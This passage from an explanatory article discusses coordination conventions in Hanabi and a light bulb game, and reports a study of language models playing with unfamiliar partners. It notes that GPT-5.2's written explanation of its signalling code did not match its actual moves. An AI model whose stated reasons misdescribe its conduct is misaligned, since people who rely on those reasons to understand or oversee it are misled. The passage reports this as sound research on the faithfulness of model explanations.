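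Suppose the guesser holds 1B and 2A, the hinter holds 1B and 3C, and both players know this. If the target is 1B, the natural hint is 1B. If the target is 2A, neither of the hinter's cards shares a feature with it. The hinter can still name 3C, because the guesser can infer that a hinter who meant 1B would have named 1B. Ben reasoned in much the same way about Ann's red hint.

A pair could do equally well by reversing the code, so that 3C means 1B and 1B means 2A. People would find this perverse, but self-play doesn't discourage it. Relabelling the features, as Other-Play does with colours, wouldn't rule it out either, because the rule "name the less similar card" works however the numbers and letters are relabelled, just as "name the more similar card" does.

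An agent therefore needs another reason to favour resemblance, and the design of its network could provide one. Many networks have a separate output for each move, and nothing connects the output for "name 1B" to the 1B that the agent sees on the table. If the network instead receives each move as a set of features, it can compare them directly with the features of the cards. In Hanabi, the same comparison would favour using "red" to point to a red card rather than to mean "play slot 5". It wouldn't determine whether the partner should play the red card or save it, because both readings refer to the same card.

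### Language models and their stated reasons

Language models can read a description of a convention and write out their reasons for a move. Dizdarević and colleagues suggest that Hanabi with their human proxies would be an excellent test of how well such models reason about a partner. If a model's stated reasons were accurate, people could use them to understand its signalling conventions.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested several models on the light bulb game described earlier. Ann can use the light to signal whether the pet is a cat or a dog, but an unfamiliar partner may not share her code, so her best choice is to remove the barrier for a guaranteed 5 points.

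In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played as Ann and GPT-5.2 as Ben. Gemini wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but chose "on" for cat, explaining that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 called "light on = dog" the "natural convention" and guessed accordingly. Both explanations sound plausible, but they support opposite codes.

Hayler and colleagues then gave each model the same position 100 times. Gemini's moves matched its stated code, and it could coordinate with a copy of itself, but GPT-5.2's moves didn't match its explanation. As Ben, it had described the light as a deliberate signal of which animal was there. When it played as Ann, it removed the barrier about 75% of the time and otherwise tended to turn on the light whichever animal it saw. Someone who relied on its explanation to read its signals would learn nothing about the animal. This test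 compares one written explanation with a count of moves, so it doesn't show how often such mismatches occur.

Grok, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking also turned the light on for both animals.

The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the barrier only about 5% of the time and nearly always turned on the light. It behaved as if a copy would find the same code natural, but it didn't consistently favor any one code.

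Changing the wording also changed the models' behaviour, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "on" and "off" with "red" and "blue", the GPT models removed the barrier more often. Qwen3-14B became more likely to end the game immediately, especially when the description was in German. A person who had learned how a model signals in one version of the game might find that it behaves differently in another.

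More capable models weren't reliably better. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think usually made the best choice in the original game, but the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the barrier more often when asked to reason more, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues report similar failures in a simplified version of Hanabi.

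They also had models write a program to play both roles in each of their games. A person can learn the conventions by reading such a program line by line, but a partner who sees only the moves still has to infer them. Programs written independently often used incompatible conventions and scored lower together than each did with itself.

Hayler and colleagues address the problem by giving all the models the same written principles for cooperating with strangers. In the light bulb game, the principles led the models to remove the barrier consistently. They earned 5 points instead of the 10 that a shared code would give, but their partner no longer had to guess what the light meant.
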